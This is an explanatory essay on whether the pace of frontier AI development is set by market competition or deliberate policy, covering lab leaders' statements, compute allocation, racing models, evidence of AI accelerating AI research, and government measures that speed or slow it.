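# Market forces and deliberate policy in setting the pace of AI development

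## What is the difference between a market pace and a chosen pace?

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable AI models. These labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete for customers, investors and researchers, and the speed of AI progress is largely a by-product of that competition. People could also set the speed deliberately. A lab might hold back a model until the lab trusts it, rivals might agree on a limit, and a government might impose a limit or fund faster development. Whether to leave the speed to competition or set it deliberately became a practical question in 2026, because the heads of some leading labs said publicly that they would rather go slower.

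On 20 January 2026, at Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist interviewed Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at just about everything. Amodei thought AGI might be one or two years off, and Hassabis five to ten. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis suggested that a "slightly slower pace" than even his own forecast might be good for society, though it would require coordination. "I prefer your timelines," Amodei said. When Minton Beddoes pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement that bound both sides was very hard to get. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition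 would be between him and Hassabis, and the two of them could work that out.

At the end Minton Beddoes remarked that perhaps everyone should hope it takes longer. "I would prefer that," said Hassabis. "I think that would be better for the world." (The newsletter Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* credited this line to Amodei, and other writers have repeated the slip. The second transcript, Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), also has Hassabis speaking it.)

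That same week, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to join. "I think so," he said. The writer Robert Wright, in a newsletter excerpted in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), called this a pretty easy thing to say, since nobody expects the other companies to agree any time soon. A promise that depends on every rival agreeing requires nothing of Hassabis now, so it is weak evidence of what he would do if they did agree. Still, his remarks support the more modest conclusion that a lab's speed is a poor guide to the speed its chief executive would choose for everybody. Anthropic has taken the same position as a company. In June 2026 it called a worldwide slowdown "likely" a good thing, Channels TV reported, and warned that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead.

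### Pace, diffusion and pause

In this debate, the pace of AI means how fast the capabilities of the best models rise. Diffusion is the speed at which AI spreads through offices, hospitals and factories. People often confuse the two. At Davos, Amodei said he expected AI to beat humans at everything within perhaps two years, but that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could take up to five years to disappear. He admitted that the figures seem inconsistent, and attributed the difference to the time it takes employers to replace people and workers to adapt. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, was talking about diffusion when he suggested at the same meeting that the rollout of AI might have to slow to prevent civil unrest. A country could slow the rollout while its labs kept training new models as fast as before.

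The market pace is the pace that would result if no company, group of companies or government acted to change it. It isn't necessarily fast. In early 2026, shortages of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, were slowing the labs down. "Look, it may be a good thing that it's not as fast," Demis Hassabis told Semafor in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. He may have welcomed the delay, but nobody had chosen it, so it was part of the market pace, as a speedup from a glut of cheap chips would be.

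The words "in order to" make that definition depend on a company's motive, so its boundary is unclear. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026. A company that stops work on a faulty product to protect its customers and reputation is doing ordinary business, which the market pace already includes, whereas one that stops to give the world more time before the next model exists is choosing a pace. The two can look identical from outside. Nobody can simply infer the market pace from a chart of recent progress, because some of that progress may already reflect decisions to hold back.

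Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of development without stopping it, whereas a pause stops it for a while. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explicitly says that pacing does not mean halting training. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Many of the AI company employees who signed a July 2026 letter on pacing "don't want a pause", Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026), and the letter did not ask any company to slow down right away. Even a complete pause on new models would not stop diffusion, since customers could keep finding uses for the models they already had.

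### Where the computing power goes

Most of these choices are about compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that labs use to train, study and run models. Compute was Anthropic's largest expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a lab divides its computing power among three main uses. The lab can serve customers, which takes some chip time for every answer a chatbot gives. It can do capability research, which makes the next AI system better. Or it can do safety research, which in Gan's model builds up knowledge that makes later catastrophes less likely.

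Capability research involves more than one large training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went into the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for work such as trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took roughly 23 and 12 percent. The sample is small and the estimates are quite uncertain, but final runs took a minority of the spending at all three companies, so a limit that covered only those runs would miss most of the work that advances the frontier.

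Labs publish little about how they divide their total compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes most of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending to research and training, and the rest to serving customers. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week at one company is thin evidence, and the figure depends heavily on what Anthropic counts as safety work. Perhaps more telling, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects its numbers to change if labs ever coordinate on pacing, so by its own account it is not working as it would under an agreement.

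*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative example of such a shift. In it, pacing cuts capability research from 66 percent of a lab's compute to 20 percent and gives customers 51 percent, so the chips stay in use but on different work.

In Gan's model, more safety research delays new capabilities only if the lab takes the extra compute from capability research. If the lab takes it from customers instead, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before.

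### Externality, hazard rate, equilibrium

Three terms from economics come up again and again in arguments about the pace.

An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on other people and so doesn't enter that person's decision. A lab that trains a more powerful model gets the revenue, while everyone shares the risk that the model does serious damage. But a lab whose model helps to find a cure collects only part of what the cure is worth to patients. The existence of externalities therefore doesn't settle whether the market pace is too fast or too slow.

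The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. For example, a water heater with a 2 percent chance of bursting in any month, if it hasn't burst already, has about a 22 percent chance of bursting within a year. For AI, the effect of slowing down depends largely on where the hazard is assumed to come from. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a mathematical model of two competing firms, assumes that it comes from developing the technology and not from using it, so a firm that stops developing can keep selling what it has at no further risk. In Gan's model, going slower also means longer exposure to the hazard at each level of capability, and the extra safety knowledge has to make up for that.

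An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. When the front rows at a concert stand up, everyone behind them has to stand too, and the view is no better than before, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. Fudenberg and Koh find that AI firms are in a similar position once the danger is large compared with the profit from continuing. Each firm then wants to stop if, and only if, its rival stops too. If the firms are very slow to notice that a rival has stopped, both can end up racing forever, although each would prefer that both stop. *Transformer* called the executives' position a prisoner's dilemma, which strictly speaking is worse, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side would keep going even after the other had stopped.

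The firms in *Racing to Ruin* care only about their own profits. An agreement between them would deal with the harm they do to each other, but it would not make them consider the harm to anyone outside the industry. The pace that labs would choose together may therefore still be wrong for everyone else.

### Prediction, power and value

Arguments about the pace of AI development tend to mix up three questions, which are a prediction question about what will happen if nobody intervenes, a power question about whether anyone could change the pace, and a value question about whether anyone should.

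An investor on a conference panel might say, "The money is committed and the chips are on order. AI that can do any office job will be here by 2029. So all this talk of slowing down is pointless, and governments should get out of the way." Her first two sentences are a prediction, and it may be a good one. But "pointless" implies that nobody has the power to change the pace, and she has offered no support for that. Orders for chips are evidence of how fast labs will go if left alone, but very weak evidence of what they would do under a law that made them use half of those chips to serve customers. Her "should" is a value judgment, which needs its own argument about AI's benefits and harms to people. Her position is also odd as a whole, because if nobody could change the pace, she would have little reason to care whether governments tried.

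It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and assume that something can be done because it should be done. Someone who says that AI might kill us all, so the world will simply have to stop, hasn't explained how anyone would make it stop.

At Davos, Amodei kept his prediction (one to two years), his value judgment ("I prefer your timelines") and his claim about power (that an enforceable agreement is difficult) fairly separate. But his "can't" had two meanings. Anthropic can stop its own training runs whenever it likes, but it can't stop frontier development alone, and it might lose its business if it stopped its own runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the building of AI.

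The questions are distinct, but their answers are related. Whether a single lab should slow down depends a good deal on whether doing so would change anything.

### Who could choose, and what they might want

A single lab can act immediately, as OpenAI did when it paused some training, but it controls only its own models. Labs acting together could cover much more of the frontier. Amodei, who proposes this for companies in democratic countries, warns that some forms of it are legally difficult and would need government support. One government can set a limit for every lab within its reach and decide who can buy the chips. Several governments together could in principle cover everyone. Hassabis told Bloomberg that even the whole West acting together would be "no use" unless the world agreed on some minimum standards. He would like the last steps to AGI to happen in an international research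 center modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Each larger group covers more of the frontier but is harder to assemble, and a group that includes rival powers must also check that its members keep their commitments.

As for what any of them should do, opinion falls into roughly five camps.

- The pace can't be changed. This is more or less what the industry insiders in Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, suspect when they say that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.
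- It can be changed but shouldn't be, because delay costs lives and wealth, or because the people doing the slowing would do it badly.
- It should be limited, so that safety work has time to keep up. Amodei now holds this view, though he thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.
- It should be stopped for now, as the open letter of 2023 demanded when it asked labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months.
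- Its direction matters more than its speed, so the effort should go into deciding which kinds of AI get built and who benefits from them.

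## What sets the pace of AI development today?

AI currently improves quickly because investment leads to better models, which attract more investment. Investors expect large profits from AI, so they fund labs. Labs spend the money on chips and data centers, which let researchers test more ideas and train bigger models. Better models attract more customers, and investors respond to the growing sales by putting up more money. During 2026, models also began to contribute directly by doing a noticeable part of the research behind their own successors.

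### Revenue, borrowing and compute

According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In the first months of 2026 it was growing at an annualized rate of eight times. Part of this speedup comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the shift toward Anthropic raises the combined growth rate even if neither company's own rate changes.

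AI labs commit to buying compute based on revenue they expect but don't yet have. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, which equals about twelve years of revenue at its sales rate in the second quarter of 2026. Another year of tenfold growth would raise its annual revenue to roughly $460 billion and make the plan look affordable. If growth stalled, the company would owe money for chips without enough revenue to cover them. A change in investor sentiment could therefore alter the pace of AI development even if the technology stayed the same.

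The big cloud companies, which own many of the data centers, are making the same bet. Early in 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, Alphabet $175 to $185 billion, and Meta $115 to $135 billion. They borrow when their cash isn't enough, as Meta did by selling $30 billion of bonds in October 2025.

Much of this money buys computing power for research and training. The compute used to train frontier models has grown by a factor of four to five each year (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024, *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*). Algorithms have improved as well. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, though the data were consistent with anything from five to fourteen months. At the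 eight-month rate, a lab could match last year's model with about a third of last year's compute.

A good idea can also change the pace of AI development. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. So when progress speeds up at a lab that uses a lot of AI, its use of AI isn't necessarily the cause.

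### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In the fall of 2026, evidence came out from inside all three leading labs, and it doesn't agree.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews.

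The public part of the evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. After October 2025, its scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

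METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's speedup. It guessed, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. Taken literally, that means Anthropic moved at about twice its old speed with AI's help and would have moved at about 1.2 times its old speed without it.

Readers can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and its stated reason was that this information could speed up other developers. METR also had no controlled comparison with a similar company working without AI. The Associated Press report in Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), said the company was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier,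 but omitted the qualifier "well-specified tasks". Benchmarks measure such tasks best, and METR was unsure how far the result extends to messier work.

Estimates of the speedup kept rising as data came in, which is some reason to trust the direction of the finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that two successive Anthropic documents then gave estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. But the latest increase came largely from adding unreleased models to the chart. Mowshowitz concedes that one could still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The trend depends heavily on its last few points, so it could look different in six months.

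A factor of two also matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. In August 2026 the company said in a public document that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*,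 concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

#### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, looks much more closely at daily work. Its best-known figure covers tasks that researchers give to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step jobs on their own. From March to October, agents' success rate without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over that period, so researchers may simply have learned what to delegate.

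The average also combines very uneven results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at complex code for running finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the agents' daily running time had grown elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. Both figures measure effort, so an agent that runs all night without making progress adds as much to them as one that finds something. In interviews, staff complained about "AI slop" and the agents' judgment. For the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with the ideas they reviewed, but they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

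Anthropic reports that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself. Comparing this figure with OpenAI's 46 percent does not show that OpenAI is further along.

#### Google's contrary report

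By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described no significant speedup in the company's own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's internal capability index had climbed at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, but Google attributed that to more compute and organizational investment. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

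In an interview published on November 29, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it used an index, while the interview, as reported, included no measurement of the speedup. The two statements may also describe different things, since AI could help a lab release models more often even if each one improves less on the last.

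Some of the conflict between the labs arises because they measure different things. Google's 88 percent measures autonomy, which is a poor guide to speed. A programmer who steers ten agents at once takes part in every change but may still get through far more work than before. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, even though it judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. The difference in measures doesn't explain why Anthropic's index bent upward when the other index didn't. Perhaps Anthropic uses AI better, perhaps its earlier scores were too low, or perhaps its index favors tasks that its models have been getting good at. Most of the evidence that could decide between these explanations is redacted.

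### What a doubled pace would require

Cotra also worked backward from METR's result to how much AI must be helping each researcher.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Because the two multiply, their growth rates (on a logarithmic scale) add. If algorithms contribute *a* per year and compute contributes *c*, progress is *a* + *c* per year. To double it while compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to contribute 2*a* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times their old rate. If compute had contributed half as much as algorithms, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast, and if the two had contributed equally, three times as fast. Cotra gives the same range, then widens it to between two and three because the size of the speedup is uncertain.

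Researchers also need compute for experiments, which faster thinking doesn't provide. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter about equally and uses a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas) in which the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labor. Making discoveries two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labor. Because the easy ideas also run out sooner, she estimates that it takes perhaps ten times the labor, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

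That agreement is weaker support than it looks. If discovery rose with the cube root of labor instead, the same speedup would need 8 to 27 times the labor, and nobody has measured which root is right. A tenfold gain would also require speeding up nearly all of the work. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, one participant considered a job in which half of the time goes to something other than coding, which could go only twice as fast even if code became instant. By the same reasoning, a tenfold gain requires that no more than a tenth of the old work stay at its old speed. That seems unlikely when the agents' own users criticize their research judgment. So either AI helps with much more than code, or the doubling has other causes too.

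Naam, a technology writer, had already argued against a self-feeding loop in AI development in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the popular forecasts are far too fast, based on internal data from OpenAI and Google. Forecasters often measure AI by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human would need. Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam gets a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success for the best models of September 2026. For real work, Naam estimates a horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI, which is 133 times shorter, and about 9 minutes inside Google.

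This is a serious problem for anyone who uses benchmark horizons to forecast what AI will do in an office, but less of a problem for the claim that research has sped up. Suppose an agent attempts a three-hour task, succeeds 46 percent of the time, and its user spends fifteen minutes checking each result. The agent still saves more than an hour per attempt on average. Researchers can also give agents tasks they will probably fail, which lowers the success rate without slowing anyone down. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has released less, so the strongest evidence for acceleration and the strongest against it come from different companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

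### Chips, power and debt

An AI accelerator consists of a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, joined in a step called advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the memory, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC does most of the packaging. If either memory or packaging capacity runs short, finished processors can't be made into accelerators, and a new factory takes years to build. Hassabis half welcomed a memory shortage of this kind early in 2026.

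The chips also need electricity. The International Energy Agency reported in *Energy and AI* (2025) that a data center can be running within two or three years, while a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight. It warned that delays threatened about a fifth of planned data center projects. Some developers avoid the wait by burning gas on site, which costs more and attracts lawsuits.

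Debt could stop the loop more suddenly than any of these. A late electrical transformer delays one building, but if lenders decide that AI revenue will disappoint, borrowing costs rise for every borrower in the same week. Chips also lose value quickly, so lenders who accept them as collateral can't wait long for the revenue to arrive.

These constraints all limit compute. Better algorithms get more out of the chips a lab already has, so automated research could keep up the pace during a hardware shortage, at least until there are too few chips to run the experiments. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that assessment as well.

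### The view that diffusion is the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the focus on AI labs is misplaced. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and getting people to adopt them, and they expect the later stages to set the pace. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades. Factories took about forty years to get much out of electric power because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. In medicine and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

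Slow diffusion could hold back the models too. Many skills can't be learned from text or simulations, the two argue, so AI can improve at them only by being used in the real world and making small mistakes. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, by Hall, covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that offers some support for this. According to the report, researchers use AI a great deal, but it helps them less with physical laboratory work. Slow adoption would also deprive AI labs of revenue.

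So far the labs have not run short of revenue. AI research is also unusual in that the people who build the tool are its first users, with no regulator or skeptical customer in between. AI could become much more powerful before most hospitals have finished a pilot project if work inside the labs is enough to keep capabilities rising, but not if further progress requires experience from those hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that AI will affect the economy slowly. Their case for slow progress at the frontier depends on progress requiring that outside experience, which the fall's evidence has made less likely without ruling it out.

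### Why forecasts divide people over policy

People who disagree about whether to slow AI often disagree about how fast it will advance without intervention. Cotra argues that if the present acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. On that view, a rule that takes two years to write would come too late, and a three-month delay could be a large part of the time left to prepare. If the effects of AI instead take decades, governments can watch for harm and correct it repeatedly, so limiting development would give up benefits to gain time that governments would have had anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend making society more resilient to misuse and accidents, and they oppose policies meant to keep AI in few hands.

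The two groups could hold identical values and still recommend opposite laws because their forecasts differ. A better forecast would settle part of the argument, which is a good reason to publish the redacted evidence, but people can respond differently to the same information. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down even as the company described how much faster it was going. An investor could respond to the same description by buying shares.

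### Public policies that hasten AI

The American government intervenes in the AI market and has said it wants development to move fast. The White House titled its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race*.

The broadest help comes from a July 2025 tax law that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment, including AI chips, in the year they buy it. They can do the same with the cost of research done in the United States. Compared with spreading the deduction equally over five years, deducting the cost of chips immediately saves a company about 3 percent of their price, assuming a 21 percent tax rate and an 8 percent cost of capital. That is about $3 billion for a company that buys $100 billion of chips, but it is small compared with the growth in compute, which increases several times over every year. The law covers almost every industry, so it isn't strictly a decision about the pace of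 AI. Nobody appears to have measured its effect on AI capabilities.

Many states also exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by companies that used the exemption would not have come to the state without it. Much of that investment would presumably have gone to another state, so the estimate shows mostly how the exemption affects where data centers are built, and very little about how it affects the number built nationwide.

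Permits and land may matter more, because they affect the slowest step. A July 2025 executive order directed agencies to speed up approval of large data centers and opened federal land to them, and the Department of Energy picked four of its own sites. If these measures brought a large data center into use a year early, a lab could train models there a year earlier. No one has published an estimate of how much time the order has saved.

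Public funding for AI is modest compared with private spending. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to encourage chip factories in the United States, about a fifth of what Amazon alone planned to invest in 2026. The Genesis Mission, begun in November 2025, puts national laboratories' data and supercomputers to work on AI for science. The effect of these programs on frontier models is unknown. The government also buys AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full amount would have covered about three days of Anthropic's compute in the spring of 2026. Such contracts may help the companies more by reassuring other customers, but no one has measured that effect.

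The federal government has also tried to remove state AI laws. A budget bill in Congress included a ten-year ban on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to take it out. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't repeal a state's law, but it can make other states hesitate to pass one. Any increase in the pace of AI development would depend on how much the laws were slowing labs down.

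### Policies that hold it back

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed with the RAISE Act. Neither law requires a lab to wait before training a bigger model. Complying takes lawyers and safety staff, but a company with billions in revenue has plenty of both, so any delay is probably slight, though no study has measured it.

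The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. Its stricter rules for "high-risk" systems mostly concern uses such as hiring, credit and education, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules by up to sixteen months. The high-risk rules and their postponement therefore mainly affect the diffusion of AI in Europe. People who cite them as proof that Europe is slowing AI, or has stopped doing so, are usually describing diffusion rather than frontier development. No one has measured the Act's effect on either separately from the effects of Europe's high energy prices and smaller supply of investment.

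Local opposition to data centers is the closest thing to a measured constraint on the pace of AI development. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $98 billion in American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. But a developer who loses a vote in one county often builds in the next, some of the delayed projects will open anyway, and not every data center trains AI. The count is therefore an upper limit on lost capacity, and nobody has published a model that converts it into months of lost progress.

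American limits on selling advanced chips to China are the largest deliberate restraint on AI development, but they apply to foreign labs. The remaining restraint on American labs is the courts. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries, the biggest copyright settlement on record at the time. At its 2026 rate, the company spends that much on compute in less than four weeks. An order to withdraw a model would harm the company far more than the payment, but the judge in that case had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, and Anthropic kept training.

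## Would AI arrive on the same schedule whatever anyone chose?

Some people think that technology follows its own course, so policies like these can make little difference in the end. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes a bold case for this view. The three worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, as Fortune reported. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

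Their argument begins with the order in which inventions become possible. Nobody can make a telescope before somebody has learned to grind lenses, but once lenses exist, somebody soon will. As evidence they cite inventions made independently at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminum in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines a month apart in 1937. They add that societies with no contact develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a standing army in a civilization that had developed apart from his own for more than 10,000 years.

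The last premise is that a country that turns down a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages will fall behind the countries that adopt it. Since AI could in principle do any job, the conclusion is that somebody will build AI that replaces workers entirely, and that it will outcompete AI that only assists them.

Calling a technology "inevitable" can mean that it will arrive sooner or later, that it will arrive around a certain date, that it will come before or after some other technology, or that it will take a particular form. The Mechanize founders think that people will develop roughly the same technologies, in the same order and in the same way, whatever they choose. They claim much less about dates. They write that barriers "only delay the inevitable", and they allow that delay may be possible even for very powerful technologies. Somebody who wants advanced AI to come five years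 later could accept most of this. The founders' case against delay rests instead on the medical cures and great wealth they expect from full automation, a value judgment to which they give only a few paragraphs.

### How often do people invent the same thing?

Sociologists have been listing cases of simultaneous invention for a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 in 1922, and Robert Merton had found 261 by 1961, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. Merton (1963) also noted that people kept discovering the pattern of simultaneous invention independently of one another, including lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists.

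Merton hypothesized that every discovery is in principle a multiple one. If a discovery seems to have only one author, other people working on it probably gave up when they heard the news. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish, an English scientist who left much of his work unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries without him, so individual genius can't have been necessary. But the example also shows how long the second discoverer can take. Cavendish had found what we now call Ohm's law by 1781, and Georg Ohm published it 46 years later, in 1827.

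We can't judge how common simultaneous discoveries are from a list of them, because nobody lists the ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 percent said somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which implies that about 2.5 percent are beaten at some point during a project. In structural biology, where teams deposit their protein models in a shared databank before publication, more than one team had independently worked on 2.9 percent of the proteins. Formal disputes over who had invented something first affected about 0.02 percent of American patent applications.

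Clancy then estimates how long it would take someone else to publish an idea if its discoverer dropped it. If the chance of that happening is *p* each year, the chance that nobody has published the idea after *n* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 2 to 3 percent, the idea has a 54 to 67 percent chance of still being unpublished after twenty years. Clancy assumes for this calculation that the chance stays constant and that all ideas are alike, but he doubts both assumptions. He finds independent discovery relatively common for ideas that people already know will be big.

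When several labs are pursuing the same AI breakthrough, one lab that gives up probably delays it very little. Suppose there is an even chance each year that one of the labs succeeds. The average wait is then two years, compared with forty years if the annual chance were 2.5 percent. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Google and Anthropic had comparable models within about a year, although knowing that it could be done must have helped them.

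This doesn't apply to a limit on every lab, because studies of multiple discovery take the number of people searching as given. A limit that took chips or researchers away from every lab would lower *p* itself. Clancy's historical cases suggest that discovery depends heavily on who is looking for what. When the First World War cut German scientists off from their French and British colleagues, the topics of the two sides' papers grew less similar each year. During the Cold War, an American mathematician was stuck for twenty years on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied in depth.

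### Why refusing a technology is hard

In his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described how competition can drive technological change even when people choose freely. Historians who study individual inventors tend to see people making free choices, while scholars who study whole centuries see trends that nobody chose. Dafoe thinks both can be right. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that any group is free to ignore a new technology, but once one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others have to copy that group or lose resources to it. Leaders usually see this coming and adapt before they go bankrupt or lose a war, so the pressure is hard to observe in any single decision.

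Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, offer some support from international politics. They argue that countries adopt technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that more competition between states makes them adopt it faster. They study how countries adopt existing inventions, mostly foreign ones, so their work is better evidence of how technology spreads than of how soon anyone invents it.

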